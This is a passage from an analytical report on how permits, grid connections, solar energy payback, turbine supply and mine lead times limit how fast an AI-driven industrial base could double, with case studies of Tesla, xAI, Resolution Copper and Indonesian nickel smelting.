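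Ten doublings would also take nearly 12 years at Binder's 14 months per doubling. The half of the stockpile meant for the last doubling would sit in a warehouse for more than ten years while rivals bought better chips. A group would do better to stockpile for three or four doublings and use those years to build a mature-node chip plant. It could then make its own motor drivers and sensors, but would still have to buy AI servers or find the electricity to run less efficient ones.

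## Permits and power at Tesla and xAI sites

A group with enough robots and chips would still need land, permits and electricity. Tesla built one car factory in Shanghai, where officials could remove obstacles to the project, and another in the German state of Brandenburg, where opponents could challenge it in court. The AI company xAI built data centres around Memphis, Tennessee, faster than the utilities could supply them with power. Elon Musk runs both companies and both had plenty of money, so most of their delays had causes other than a shortage of money.

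### Shanghai and Brandenburg

Tesla signed an agreement with Shanghai's government in July 2018 and broke ground on a factory there in January 2019. According to Denain and Rivière, the factory was making trial cars eight months later. This was quick even for China, where new factories usually take 10 to 12 months. It was the first car plant in China that a foreign carmaker owned outright, and state-owned banks helped to finance it.

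The German factory, in Grünheide, took about two years from the first tree-felling to the first deliveries. The table gives approximate times for each stage. It combines construction and equipment installation in one row because the two overlapped at both Tesla sites.

| Stage | Shanghai | Brandenburg |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement or announcement to first work on site | 6 months | 3 months |
| Construction and equipment, up to the first trial cars | 8 months | 20 months |
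| Commissioning, up to the first deliveries | 4 months | 5 months |
| Total | 18 months | 28 months |

Tesla started work sooner in Brandenburg than in Shanghai because German law lets a company build before it has a final permit, if the authorities expect to grant one. Tesla built almost the whole factory under 19 provisional permits. If the state had refused the final permit, Tesla would have had to clear the site at its own expense.

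Waiting for permits therefore caused less of the delay than the dates suggest. A court stopped the tree-felling for a few days in February 2020, and another ruling halted part of it that December to protect hibernating lizards and snakes. Tesla caused some of the delay itself by adding a battery plant to its application, which meant a second round of public consultation. The wait had its clearest effect in late 2021, when Tesla was building test cars that it was not allowed to sell. The final permit came on 4 March 2022, and Tesla delivered its first cars 18 days later. So waiting for permits probably accounts for most of the commissioning time, but only part of the 20 months before it.

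Environmental groups separately challenged the licence that let the local water association pump more groundwater. On the day Tesla received its permit, a court found the licence legally flawed. The state let the pumping continue, so the factory opened anyway.

The governments of Shanghai and Brandenburg both wanted their Tesla factories, but government support was enough only in Shanghai. German law lets residents and environmental groups object to a project and sue to stop it.

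### Building faster than the grid in Memphis

xAI opened its first Memphis data centre, Colossus 1, in July 2024. Energy Central's *Massive xAI Colossus supercomputer is now connected to new substation in Tennessee!* puts the building time at 122 days, with 92 more to double its computing capacity. Setting up the computers took 19 days, according to Tom's Hardware, for a job that the head of the chip company Nvidia said usually takes four years.

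These times are so short partly because xAI moved into an empty factory where Electrolux had made household appliances. *2025 xAI Update* (2025), from the city's utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), notes that the site already had large water and gas mains. Other American companies have also saved time by reusing factories. Denain and Rivière estimate that refitting a car plant in the United States takes 6 to 10 months, compared with two years or more for building a new one. Ford converted a plant in Louisville to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months.

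Power took longer, because running the first 100,000 AI chips at once needed about 155 megawatts and the grid supplied 8 when the site opened. xAI generated the rest on site, which is known as behind-the-meter power. It relied on this even more for Colossus 2, a larger data centre a few miles away, for which it installed trailer-mounted gas turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi.

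| Date | Source of power | Megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Grid supply to Colossus 1 | 8 |
| Late 2024 | The same, after a substation upgrade | 50 |
| Mid-2025 | The same, with a new substation | 150 |
| August 2025 | 18 trailer turbines for Colossus 2 | 364 |
| July 2026 | 69 trailer turbines for Colossus 2 | 1,702 |

The turbine figures are the total expected output, with every turbine running at once, of the units in an inventory attached to the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* of July 2026. On these figures, xAI installed more than twice as much generating capacity in four weeks as the grid had provided in a year.

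Trailer turbines can quickly provide power for a growing industrial base, but it would still depend on others for the turbines and gas. After ten doublings, 1.7 gigawatts would become more than 1,700, exceeding the capacity of all the power plants in the United States.

### How a large site gets connected

A utility has to protect the supply of its existing customers before it connects a new one. At Colossus 1, xAI's request for its first 150 megawatts went through five steps:

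1. xAI applied to MLGW for a fixed amount of power.
2. MLGW and the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal corporation that supplies it, studied how the new load would affect the local and regional grid.
3. TVA's board voted on the request, as it must for any load above 100 megawatts. It approved this one in November 2024.
4. xAI paid for a new substation and for upgrades to the transmission system.
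5. The utilities energised the substation, about a year after the data centre opened. xAI had to agree to cut its use when demand is high.

The study comes early because a single large customer can cause power cuts for everyone else. It also shows which lines and transformers need upgrading, so engineers can't finish designing the connection without it.

A second 150 megawatts for the same building needed its own study, upgrades, substation and TVA vote. xAI started building the substation before the vote, taking the same kind of risk as Tesla took in Brandenburg. MLGW expected to deliver the power by December 2025. But in August 2026 it was supplying less than 160 megawatts to xAI's two Memphis sites combined, according to a local newspaper report cited in Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026), so most of the second 150 megawatts had apparently not arrived.

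A year is quick by American standards for a 150-megawatt grid connection. In 2024 the utility that serves northern Virginia, the world's largest cluster of data centres, warned that the biggest new sites might wait up to seven years to be connected. Power plants also wait for connections, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that American plants completed in 2023 typically started up about five years after requesting one.

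Governments and utilities have since changed some of the rules. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up environmental reviews of large data centres. That October his energy secretary told the federal energy regulator to consider standard rules for connecting loads above 20 megawatts to the grid, with faster studies for customers who agree to be cut off when power is short. A 2025 Texas law lets the grid operator disconnect new loads of 75 megawatts or more in an emergency. TVA has raised prices by 10 per cent for data centres above 5 megawatts. In general, large customers can get power sooner if they pay more and accept interruptions.

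Colossus 2 ran without grid power until late 2026. In August, TVA's board approved a supply of more than 100 megawatts, and xAI agreed to build the lines and transformers. On 29 November, Musk said that a 500-kilovolt link would provide almost a gigawatt, though Voltgrid News noted that TVA had not confirmed that figure. On 30 November, The Daily Memphian's *SpacesXSI connected to the TVA grid* reported that the site was officially connected. The connection came more than a year after the first turbines arrived.

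### The dispute over air permits

A power plant as large as the one in Southaven normally needs an air permit before construction starts. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that its turbines were exempt because they sat on trailers and each would stay for less than a year. xAI brought in 18 the next month. It kept adding more without telling the state in advance, according to Rozier (2026), *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*. When there were 46, the regulator said xAI did not have to give advance notice.

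Meanwhile xAI applied for a permit to build 41 permanent turbines with a total capacity of 1.2 gigawatts. The state granted it in March 2026, after about seven months. Suppliers then fell behind, so some of the turbines were late. If xAI had waited for the permanent turbines, its Southaven site would have produced no power for at least a year.

In July 2026 the regulator and xAI agreed on dates for removing all 69 temporary turbines, the last in July 2027. The regulator let 13 of the cleaner ones stay beyond their original 12 months, until the end of 2026. xAI promised not to bring in any more and to report every two weeks on which turbines it had shut down. Under this schedule, as many as 58 could still be running in early December 2026.

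The civil rights organisation NAACP had sued in April, arguing that the turbines were an ordinary power plant and needed a permit. Three months earlier, the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had ruled that such turbines need permits. But in June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, with support from Mississippi's governor and a senior Defense Department official, according to *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (Route Fifty, 2026). *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI* (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026) reports that the EPA's head joined them in July.

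On 19 October the court held that the government may take part in the case but can't end it, according to Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026), a statement from the NAACP's lawyers. On 30 October the judge also rejected xAI's request to dismiss the suit. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that the judge found the plant was not a mobile source under the federal rules and that the state regulator's view did not bind the court. The case continues, and the judge could still order xAI to install pollution controls or pay penalties.

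Those penalties could reach $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines in the original complaint as a separate violation, a year of maximum penalties would cost xAI about $1.2 billion. The same turbines can power roughly 41,000 of the AI servers in Binder's model, worth about $17.5 billion. Equipment typically loses 10 to 20 per cent of its value a year, so leaving those servers idle for a year would cost $1.8 billion to $3.5 billion. A fine may therefore do little to deter a company in a hurry. An order to switch off the turbines would matter much more, and the NAACP asked for one in May.

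The suit had not stopped the project by late 2026, but it showed how many people can interfere with such a project. xAI had the support of the state regulator, the governor and the federal government, and still had to defend itself against a private organisation. It also could not keep the plant secret. Neighbours complained about the hum, journalists filmed the turbines with a thermal camera on a drone, and Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center* counted 720 large Tesla batteries in a satellite image.

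### Which delays AI could shorten

Binder's fastest estimates assume that AI removes all the time spent on regulation, but these cases suggest that it could remove only some. AI could write an application in hours, check it against the rules and answer an official's questions the same day. It might also have planned the Brandenburg battery plant early enough to include it in the first application. But applicants control only part of the process. The Mississippi permit also needed a public hearing, which the state held in February 2026, and a vote by its permit board three weeks later.

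Grid studies are a better candidate for AI, because much of the work is simulating how power would flow if a line or power plant failed, and AI could run thousands of these cases quickly. The utility would still have to trust the results, since it is responsible for any blackout. Each new application also changes the grid that the next study has to model.

Robots that work through the night would speed up construction more than any other stage. But human crews got Tesla's Shanghai factory to its first trial cars in eight months and finished xAI's first data centre, which was in an existing building, in four months, so robots may save less time than the usual two-year build suggests. Noise and traffic at night would also give neighbours another reason to object.

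Getting equipment depends on other companies' factories. xAI had a permit and plenty of money but still could not get its permanent turbines on time. AI could help turbine makers expand, but they would need new plants with their own permits and power connections. A large economy could expand all its suppliers at once, while a small group has to wait in line or pay other buyers for their places.

Other people's consent is the hardest part to speed up. A board can meet sooner and a judge can hear an urgent request within days, but either can refuse. Opponents could also use AI to find errors in a permit or to file objections as fast as the company answers them. Even a granted permit doesn't guarantee construction. *TVA touts $1.7B data center deal under new large-load tariff* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that TVA recently received the first American construction permit for a small modular reactor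 but has not decided whether to build it.

Officials can remove many of these delays, as Shanghai did for Tesla and as Mississippi did for xAI for a year. A company could also look for a more permissive country, but either way a government would have to know about the project.

### One delay or a delay at every site

How much a permit delay slows a growing industrial base depends on how often the delay recurs. Suppose the base can double every 12 months but a permit takes two years.

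If the group needs permission only once, it loses two years and then grows at full speed, so it stays two years behind. At any later date it has a quarter of the capacity it would otherwise have had, because it has missed two doublings.

The result is very different if every new site has to wait two years and the group applies only for what it could build at the time. The sites that open today are then the ones it could afford two years ago, when it was smaller. To double every 12 months without delays, a base must add new capacity at a continuous rate of 0.693 of its size a year. With the wait, its growth rate g has to satisfy

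g = 0.693 × e^(−2g)

where e^(−2g) is the size of the base two years ago as a share of its size now. The solution is g = 0.347, so the base eventually doubles every two years instead of every year.

| Years since the start | No delay | One delay of two years | Two-year delay at every site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 64 | 16 | 4.7 |
| 8 | 256 | 64 | 9.4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 256 | 19 |

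The figures are multiples of the seed's capacity. After ten years, the group has three-quarters less capacity with the single delay than with no delay, and 98 per cent less with the repeated delay. Even if every site had to wait only seven months, as xAI did for its permanent turbines, the doubling time would rise from 12 months to about 16.

A repeated delay need not slow growth this much, because a permit application doesn't tie up steel the way a half-built factory does. The group could apply early for the sites it expects to need. If it forecast its growth correctly, each permit would arrive just as it had the machines to use it, and it would lose only the first two years. But with a 12-month doubling time, it would have to apply for four times the capacity it could build at the time. Officials might refuse to reserve land and power for a company that couldn't use them yet, and anyone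 who read the applications could see how fast the group planned to grow.

Officials can also replace many decisions with one. In Mississippi, a single letter exempted every trailer turbine xAI brought to Southaven, whether there were 18 or 69. The October ruling put that exemption at risk. In Brandenburg, by contrast, Tesla needed new approvals to expand. The residents of Grünheide voted against its plan in 2024, but the vote was not binding, and the council approved a smaller expansion three months later.

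## A solar supply that rebuilds itself

xAI avoided a long wait for grid power by generating its own on site, but it still had to get turbines and gas from other companies. A base that could make its own solar panels would need neither. How fast it could add power would then depend on how long a panel takes to produce as much energy as was used to make it.

### Why energy limits growth

Suppose a panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day. Its energy payback time is ten days. If its owners use all its output to make more panels, each panel adds a tenth of a new one every day, so the number of panels grows at a continuous rate of 0.1 a day and doubles in about seven days. In general,

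shortest doubling time = 0.693 × energy payback time

The number of solar panels can double in less than their energy payback time because new panels help to make others before the old ones have generated as much energy as it took to make them. Mines, smelters and machine shops all use energy, so the rest of the industrial base can't keep doubling faster than its power supply unless it keeps becoming more energy-efficient.

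In the fourth part of his study, Binder calculates how long each American industry takes to produce enough to replace its own equipment, including everything its suppliers use. He assumes robots do the work and plants run as in a wartime emergency. The table compares today's energy supply with an all-electric economy powered by ordinary solar farms.

| Industry | Payback with today's energy, days | Payback with solar power, days |
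|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 | 4 |
| Electricity | 30 | 572 |
| Machine tools | 29 | 29 |
| Iron and steel | 18 | 19 |

With solar power, electricity has a payback time of about 1.6 years, some 20 times that of machine tools. The power supply therefore needs at least 13 months to double, and the whole economy at least 17. A base that had to grow quickly would probably start with gas instead. Binder concentrates on solar because fossil fuels would eventually run short, and would cause vast carbon emissions long before that, while nuclear plants take too long to build.

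### A panel that lasts one year

Most of the material in an ordinary solar panel is there to help it survive 25 years outdoors. An economy that doubles every few months doesn't need panels to last that long, so Binder designed a panel to last one year.

His panel is a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre, slightly more than office paper. Robots would roll it out over the ground, as farmers do with plastic sheeting, and pin it down with steel staples. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light so well that each layer needs to be only half a micrometre thick. One layer absorbs visible light and the other infrared, an arrangement called a tandem cell.

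Making a square metre of this film takes 4.1 megajoules of energy. At a sunny site, sunlight averages 200 watts per square metre over day and night. The film turns a quarter of that into electricity and loses a fifth of the result to dust, heat and wiring, which leaves 40 watts. At that rate, the film takes 28 hours to generate as much energy as was used to make it.

The factories also need power at night, and the sunniest land may be far away. Binder's main example includes storage and a 1,000-kilometre transmission line.

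| Part of the system | Contribution to payback time, days |
|---|---|
| Panels | 1.8 |
| Wiring, converters and transmission line | 6.6 |
| Storage | 2.0 |
| Total | 10.4 |

Most of the energy needed to build the system goes into equipment for moving electricity, such as aluminium cable and steel towers. If the factories stood beside the panels, the system would generate the energy used to build it in 4.3 days.

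For storage, Binder chose iron-air batteries, which turn iron ore into iron when they charge and let the iron rust when they discharge. They return only about 55 per cent of the electricity put into them, compared with 85 to 90 per cent for lithium batteries. But lithium batteries take around ten times as much material for the same storage, so a base can copy itself faster with iron-air batteries, even though they waste more of its solar power.

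### From ten days to sixteen

A payback time of 10.4 days would let the power supply double every 7.2 days, but only if ore became working panels instantly and building the factories took no energy.

On average, the base spends its energy 2.4 days before the new equipment produces any power, because refining copper takes about a week, smelting aluminium takes a day, and a solar field that robots finish at sunset produces nothing until morning. If the base grows at a rate g, energy spent L days early counts as e^(gL) times as much, because the base could have used it to make other panels in the meantime. This raises the doubling time to 8.7 days.

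The factories add more. A cell for smelting aluminium takes 2.6 terajoules to build, and the metal it makes in a year takes 62 terajoules to produce. The cell therefore has to run for about 16 days before the energy that has passed through it equals the energy that went into building it. Over a working life of many years, the cost of the cell would hardly matter. But in a base that grows at a rate of g a day, the average machine is only 1/g days old, so each has had little time to earn back its cost. Binder adds up this effect for 36 processes and gets

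payback time in days = 10.4 + 154 × g

At the fastest possible growth, the payback time also equals 1/g. Solving the two equations together gives a growth rate of 0.054 a day, a payback time of nearly 19 days and a doubling time of 13 days. Most of the factories would take two or three weeks to build. The hottest would take up to five weeks because their linings crack if heated too quickly. With construction time and supply delays included, the power supply can double every 16 days at best.

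Growth would be much slower if the factories were heavier than Binder expects. When he replaced his light factories with today's industrial equipment, the doubling time rose from 13 days to 32, not counting delays. A delay adds less than its own length to the doubling time. If the base spent energy on new equipment an average of 60 days before that equipment started working, the 7.2-day doubling time for the panels, lines and batteries would rise to about 30 days.

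Sixteen days is a limit on how fast the power supply could double, not a forecast for the whole industrial base. Binder finds that if energy were free and other industries kept their present equipment, the economy would still take five and a half months to double, because steel and machinery would limit its growth. That is much faster than 17 months, but once the power supply can double in a month or two, faster panels would speed up the economy very little.

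### What nobody has built

Laboratories have made perovskite tandem cells that turn 28 per cent of sunlight into electricity, but nobody makes them on the scale Binder needs. Moisture damages perovskite, so the thin film would also have to keep out rain for a year. The iron-air battery depends on a catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours, far short of the nearly 9,000 in a year. This matters less than the problems with the solar cells, because a simpler catalyst would lower the battery's efficiency only from 55 per cent to about 50.

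The construction times are more doubtful. Binder had the AI model Claude design the factories and estimate how long robots would take to build them. Even Tesla's Shanghai factory took eight months to build and equip. A smelter is a different kind of plant, but building one in two or three weeks would still be more than ten times as fast. The 16-day figure also assumes that robots are plentiful and that materials move between plants with almost no waiting, neither of which would be true of a young base.

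Short-lived panels would also make a small group more dependent on its suppliers. Replacing the whole system every year would take less than 3 per cent of its energy, which it could easily spare. But if the group lost its supply of an ingredient such as iodine, its power would fail within about a year, whereas ordinary panels would keep working for decades. Going by Binder's materials list, a 100-gigawatt supply would contain about 9,000 tonnes of iodine, roughly a quarter of what the world produces in a year. Unless the group recycled the old film, it would have to buy that much again every year.

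### Power for a 100-megawatt factory

A private site today has to use equipment that is already on sale. A factory that uses 100 megawatts day and night would need two-thirds of the power xAI first requested from the grid for Colossus 1.

The factory uses 2,400 megawatt-hours a day. If solar panels run it directly for ten hours and lithium batteries cover the other 14, the batteries must deliver 1,400 megawatt-hours. Batteries return about 87 per cent of the energy put into them, so the panels have to produce 2,600 megawatt-hours a day, or 109 megawatts on average. Ordinary panels turn about 22 per cent of sunlight into electricity. At Binder's sunny site, with the same losses, that gives 35 watts per square metre, so the factory needs 3.1 square kilometres of panels. Adding 30 per cent for winter and cloudy days raises this to four square kilometres. Because the rows need gaps between them,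 panels on a normal solar farm cover perhaps 40 per cent of the ground, so the site takes up ten square kilometres.

The table compares this with the alternatives. The solar cost is based on panels at $1 per watt and batteries at $200 per kilowatt-hour. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Ontiveros, 2026) gives a cost of $5 billion for a gas plant that supplies a one-gigawatt data centre with no grid connection, and the gas cost here is a tenth of that. The nuclear cost is a proportional share of the roughly $35 billion spent on the two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia.

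| | Gas | Solar and batteries | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical wait in the United States | 3–4 years for a large turbine, less for small engines | 1–2 years | 10 years or more |
| Fuel | 430 tonnes of gas a day | None | About 2 tonnes of uranium fuel a year |
| Land, square kilometres | Less than 0.2 | 10 | Less than 1 |
| Cost to build | $0.5 billion | $1.2 billion | $1.6 billion |

Nuclear power is the least practical choice for a small group. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia each produce about 1,100 megawatts, roughly 11 times what a 100-megawatt factory needs, and the pair took about 15 years to complete after work began on the site. A group would also need government licences for any reactor and its fuel.

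Of the other two, gas is cheaper for a group that wants to grow. At $4 per gigajoule, the factory would spend about $30 million a year on gas, so avoiding that expense would take more than 20 years to cover the extra cost of building solar. The group could spend that extra money on a second gas plant instead. Solar makes more sense if the group doubts that it can keep buying gas.

### The queue for turbines

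Companies that can't wait for the grid have mostly chosen gas. Bartell (2026) reports in *How Behind-the-Meter Power May Ease the Grid Crisis* that grid delays of up to ten years are pushing factories as well as data centres towards on-site power. Holbrook and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis count 75 gigawatts of firm equipment orders for American data centres that will make their own power, but they expect only about 3 gigawatts of these data centres to be running by the end of 2026. SemiAnalysis sells forecasts of this market, but Cleanview, which checks projects against satellite images, gives the same figure in *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*.

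This demand has lengthened waits for equipment. *US Grid Constraints* (Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) reports that gas turbines and large transformers now take three to four years to arrive, up from about 18 months. In mid-2026 the turbine maker GE Vernova had a backlog of 116 gigawatts, up from 100 gigawatts three months earlier, and was taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*).

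An industrial base that doubles every 14 months, as in Binder's main estimate, would double three times during a three-and-a-half-year wait for turbines. To have enough when they arrived, it would have to order eight times the capacity it needed when it placed the order, and raise the money for the deposits.

Buyers can avoid the queue by using smaller machines. OpenAI's off-grid campus in Shackelford County, Texas, uses more than 500 gas engines of 4.25 megawatts each. Holbrook and colleagues count 22 manufacturers with large orders for off-grid data centres, up from 12 a year earlier. More turbines are coming too. Patel (2026) reports in *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* that Italy's Ansaldo Energia is selling turbines in the United States again while its three main rivals expand production. A rich group could therefore probably find enough engines for its first few doublings,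 though it would be bidding against the largest technology companies.

Solar panels and batteries are easier to get. Ontiveros and colleagues expect the United States to add more than 20 gigawatts of each a year. But they explain why grid planners count only a small part of this capacity as reliable. All the panels in a region stop producing at sunset, and a four-hour battery can't cover a longer shortage. A private site has the same problem in a cloudy week and can't draw power from neighbouring areas. It could keep some gas engines in reserve or let the factory stop. Some data centres already accept more interruptions to save money. Meta builds many of its AI data centres without backup generators and with a target of only 99 per cent uptime.

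### Ten doublings

If the factory's power use doubles along with its capacity, its needs grow as follows.

| Doublings | Load, megawatts | Land for solar, square kilometres | Batteries, gigawatt-hours | Gas instead of solar, tonnes a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 1.4 | 430 |
| 2 | 400 | 40 | 5.6 | 1,700 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 160 | 22 | 6,900 |
| 6 | 6,400 | 640 | 90 | 28,000 |
| 8 | 25,600 | 2,560 | 358 | 110,000 |
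| 10 | 102,400 | 10,240 | 1,434 | 440,000 |

After ten doublings, a base that ran on gas would need turbines equal to nearly all of GE Vernova's backlog and would burn more than a fifth as much gas as the United States does now. It would need other people's consent long before that. Some developers have gas delivered by road while they wait for a pipeline. If a lorry carries eight tonnes of compressed gas, the first factory needs 54 deliveries a day. After two doublings, the base needs 216, or about one every seven minutes. By then its owners would almost certainly want a pipeline, which has to cross other people's land.

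American air-pollution rules become stricter at about the same size. Holbrook and colleagues explain that a plant that could emit more than 250 tons of a pollutant a year faces a full federal review, with air-quality modelling and public comment. A fairly clean 100-megawatt turbine plant, running all year, emits roughly 120 tons of nitrogen oxides. After two doublings, it would emit about 490 tons. Equipment that removed three-quarters of the pollution would postpone the review by two doublings.

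Real gas projects of these sizes have run into trouble. Cleanview reports that the data-centre company Nebius is struggling to get an air permit for a 400-megawatt gas plant in New Jersey. This factory's supply would reach that size after two doublings. New Mexico blocked a pipeline for a 2,450-megawatt plant meant to power an OpenAI project, a size the factory's supply would pass between its fourth and fifth doublings.

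Solar power postpones the need for wider consent but does not remove it. In many places, even the first ten square kilometres would require permission from local planners, and anyone with satellite images could see the panels. A determined company could still get that much land by buying a few large ranches. By the sixth doubling, the site would be larger than the Talatan solar park in western China, which covers more than 400 square kilometres and was built because the government wanted it. A private group would be unlikely to get that far without the support of a regional or national government. At 14 months per doubling, the site would reach its second doubling after a little over two years and its sixth after seven.

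Ten doublings would take about as much land as the largest private landowner in the United States owns, or nearly the area of Lebanon. A single field that size would be 100 kilometres across, so the base would need long transmission lines even with its factories in the middle. Binder's film, which covers the ground without gaps, would need less than half as much land, about 4,500 square kilometres with the same allowance for bad weather. A base that keeps doubling would use up that saving in little more than one doubling.

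## Arizona copper and Indonesian nickel

A base that makes its own electricity still needs copper for its cables and steel for its machines, so if it keeps growing, somebody has to open more mines. In Arizona, the mining companies Rio Tinto and BHP want to mine copper that geologists found in 1995 but have yet to produce any. In Indonesia, the Chinese steelmaker Tsingshan began building a nickel-smelting park at Morowali, on the island of Sulawesi, in 2013, and opened its first smelter there two years later.

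### Thirty-one years at Resolution

The Resolution deposit lies 1.5 to 2.1 kilometres underground, about 100 kilometres east of Phoenix. Resolution Copper, the two companies' joint venture, gives the deposit's average grade as 1.5 per cent copper in its *Project Profile* (2026), about three times the grade of ore mined today. The companies expect the mine to produce about 18 million tonnes of copper over its life. Over 40 years, that would average 450,000 tonnes a year, or 2 per cent of world output.

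The depth accounts for part of the delay. Scheyder's *Timeline* (2021), a history of the project, records that Rio Tinto took five years to dig a single shaft, starting in 2009. The companies spent more than $750 million on engineering data before they began the federal permit process in 2013.

Land accounts for most of the remaining delay. Part of the deposit lies under Oak Flat, a campground that is sacred to the San Carlos Apache and that the government closed to mining in 1955. Miners would blast the ore from below and let it fall, and the ground above would sink by as much as 300 metres, according to the US Forest Service's *Background*. In 2014 Congress ordered the Forest Service to exchange Oak Flat for other land once it had published an environmental review. The Forest Service began the review in 2016 and published it in January 2021, five days before President Trump left office.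 The Biden administration withdrew it two months later. The Forest Service published a new version in June 2025, but an appeals court blocked the exchange until March 2026.

The companies now own the land but have not decided to build the mine. In August 2026 they awarded $110 million in contracts for drilling and underground work, and in November Rio Tinto approved another $144 million for feasibility studies and final design (Smith, 2026, *Rio Tinto approves $144 million investment to advance Resolution Copper project*). Arizona has not yet granted permits for water, air and mine waste. Opponents also have a lawsuit pending against the environmental review, although in September the appeals court refused to reconsider its March ruling. The chief judge, one of five who dissented, called that ruling a "tragic error" (Center for Biological Diversity, 2026, *Appeals Court Declines to Reconsider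 Oak Flat Land Transfer*).

Rio Tinto hopes to open the mine by the mid-2030s, about 40 years after the discovery. That may be optimistic. The Forest Service expects construction to take ten years, though the companies already have two deep shafts. They also have more exploring to do. *Rio Tinto expects Resolution Copper mine to open by mid-2030s* (Scheyder, 2026) reports that they could not drill 30 per cent of the deposit until they owned the land above it.

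### Smelters in two years

Indonesia banned exports of raw nickel ore in 2014, so companies that wanted the ore had to smelt it there. Tsingshan was already building at Morowali with an Indonesian partner and Chinese loans. In 2018 it started a second park at Weda Bay, on the island of Halmahera, and the park produced its first metal in 2020. Xinhua reports that Weda Bay now covers every step from mining to battery materials. Investment there has passed $20 billion and created more than 100,000 jobs, according to Global Times' *Indonesian president launches 11 Chinese-backed downstream projects* (2026).

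In 2013 Indonesia smelted roughly 100,000 tonnes of nickel. It now mines about 2.2 million tonnes a year, 60 per cent of the world's supply, and smelts nearly all of it. Its smelting output has doubled about every two and a half years, using human workers. That is about half as fast as Binder's doubling time of 14 months, even though the industry could draw on Chinese money, equipment and engineers.

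Tsingshan also avoided most of the steps that held up Resolution. Explorers had found the nickel at Weda Bay in the 1990s, at about the same time as the copper in Arizona. The ore lies near the surface, so nobody had to dig a shaft. The national government wanted smelters and gave their owners tax breaks. Companies built coal plants for their own use instead of waiting for the grid. The capacity of such plants in Indonesia grew from about 1.4 gigawatts in 2013 to nearly 11 a decade later, mostly for nickel and other metals.

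This rapid growth has harmed people who live and work near the parks. The coal plants pollute the air, and mining companies have cleared thousands of hectares of rainforest on Halmahera. An explosion at a Morowali smelter in December 2023 killed 21 workers. The Jakarta Post's *Six injured, 75 foreign workers evacuated after clash at Morowali nickel mine* (2026) describes the latest of several conflicts over mining in the area. Indonesia is an example of how fast heavy industry can grow when a state overrides objections. It is weak evidence about what a group could do alone, because Tsingshan needed the government's support and a workforce the size of a city.

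### Where sixteen years go

Mines open about 16 years after discovery on average, according to *From Discovery to Delay* (Manalo, 2026), a study of 232 projects for the data company S&P Global. The 203 mines already operating took an average of 14 years, and the 29 that have not opened will average nearly 30 if they open on schedule. American mines take an average of 29 years, which only Zambia exceeds, according to S&P Global's *United States Ranks Next to Last in Development Time for New Mines* (2024).

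Manalo also says the unopened mines will take five times as long as mines did in the 1990s. Part of that increase arises because the study includes only deposits discovered since 1990, so any mine in it that opened in the 1990s must have taken less than ten years.

The investment site Crux Investor quotes an earlier S&P Global breakdown by stage, which the table compares with Resolution.

| Stage | Average mine | Resolution |
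|---|---|---|
| Exploration and studies | 12.3 years | 18 years |
| End of studies to start of construction | 1.7 years | 13 years so far |
| Construction | 2.3 years | About 10 years expected |

The stages often overlap, since companies apply for permits while they are still studying a deposit, and Resolution's owners are still doing both. On average, construction, the stage that robots could speed up most, takes only about a seventh of the time. Robots could also drill test holes faster. A government can also withdraw permission after granting it. Ecuador revoked the environmental licence of the Loma Larga gold project in October 2025, four months after issuing it, because of local protests.

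These times exclude refining. A copper mine like Resolution produces a concentrate, which a smelter and a refinery must turn into pure metal. Weda Bay suggests that a company can build a smelter in about two years, but the company also needs a financial incentive. American smelting has become unprofitable because smelters around the world compete for too little concentrate, and some now pay for material that mines used to pay them to process. The United States therefore exports nearly half its copper concentrate, according to *CHARTS*, an article on the trade site Mining.com. Refineries also depend on other industries for supplies such as sulphuric acid. When China restricted acid exports in May 2026, the price rose so much that acid became the largest cost in producing some minerals, the International Energy Agency (IEA) found.

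Mining companies are not preparing for an industrial explosion. Resource Recycling (2026) reports a forecast that copper mine capacity will grow by 3.6 per cent a year until 2030, and refinery capacity by 2.2 per cent. At those rates, mine capacity would double in 20 years and refinery capacity in 32.

### Ordering mines before they are needed

Long lead times don't necessarily limit growth, because the owners of an industrial base can order mines in advance, as they could do with turbines or permits. If a mine takes three years to build and the base doubles every year, they can keep up by starting enough mines in each three-year cycle to multiply mining capacity by eight.

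The price of this solution is the number of mines the owners must have in progress at once. If a mine takes L years and the base doubles every T years, then

capacity in progress = (2^(L/T) − 1) × capacity already working

| Time the owners must plan for | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 14 months |
|---|---|---|
| Average construction, 2.3 years | 3.9 times | 2.9 times |
| Three years, as in the example | 7 times | 4.9 times |
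| Average from end of studies to opening, 4 years | 15 times | 10 times |
| Average from discovery to opening, 16.3 years | 80,000 times | 16,000 times |

The argument holds up well if the owners only have to build the mines. If they spend evenly over three years, half-built mines tie up about 2.4 times as much equipment and material as working ones. If working mines make up 1 per cent of the base, half-built ones take up another 2.4 per cent, which the base can supply. But the argument fails if the owners must also find the ore, because nobody can explore for 80,000 times as much copper as they use.

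In an appendix to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder puts known copper deposits at about 2.1 billion tonnes, compared with roughly 800 million tonnes mined in all of history. Nearly all of the mined copper is still in use, so doubling the world's industry would take about 800 million tonnes more, and doubling it again would take 1.6 billion. Known deposits therefore cover most of two doublings. But these deposits have owners, and some of them, like Rio Tinto and BHP, are waiting for permission to mine.

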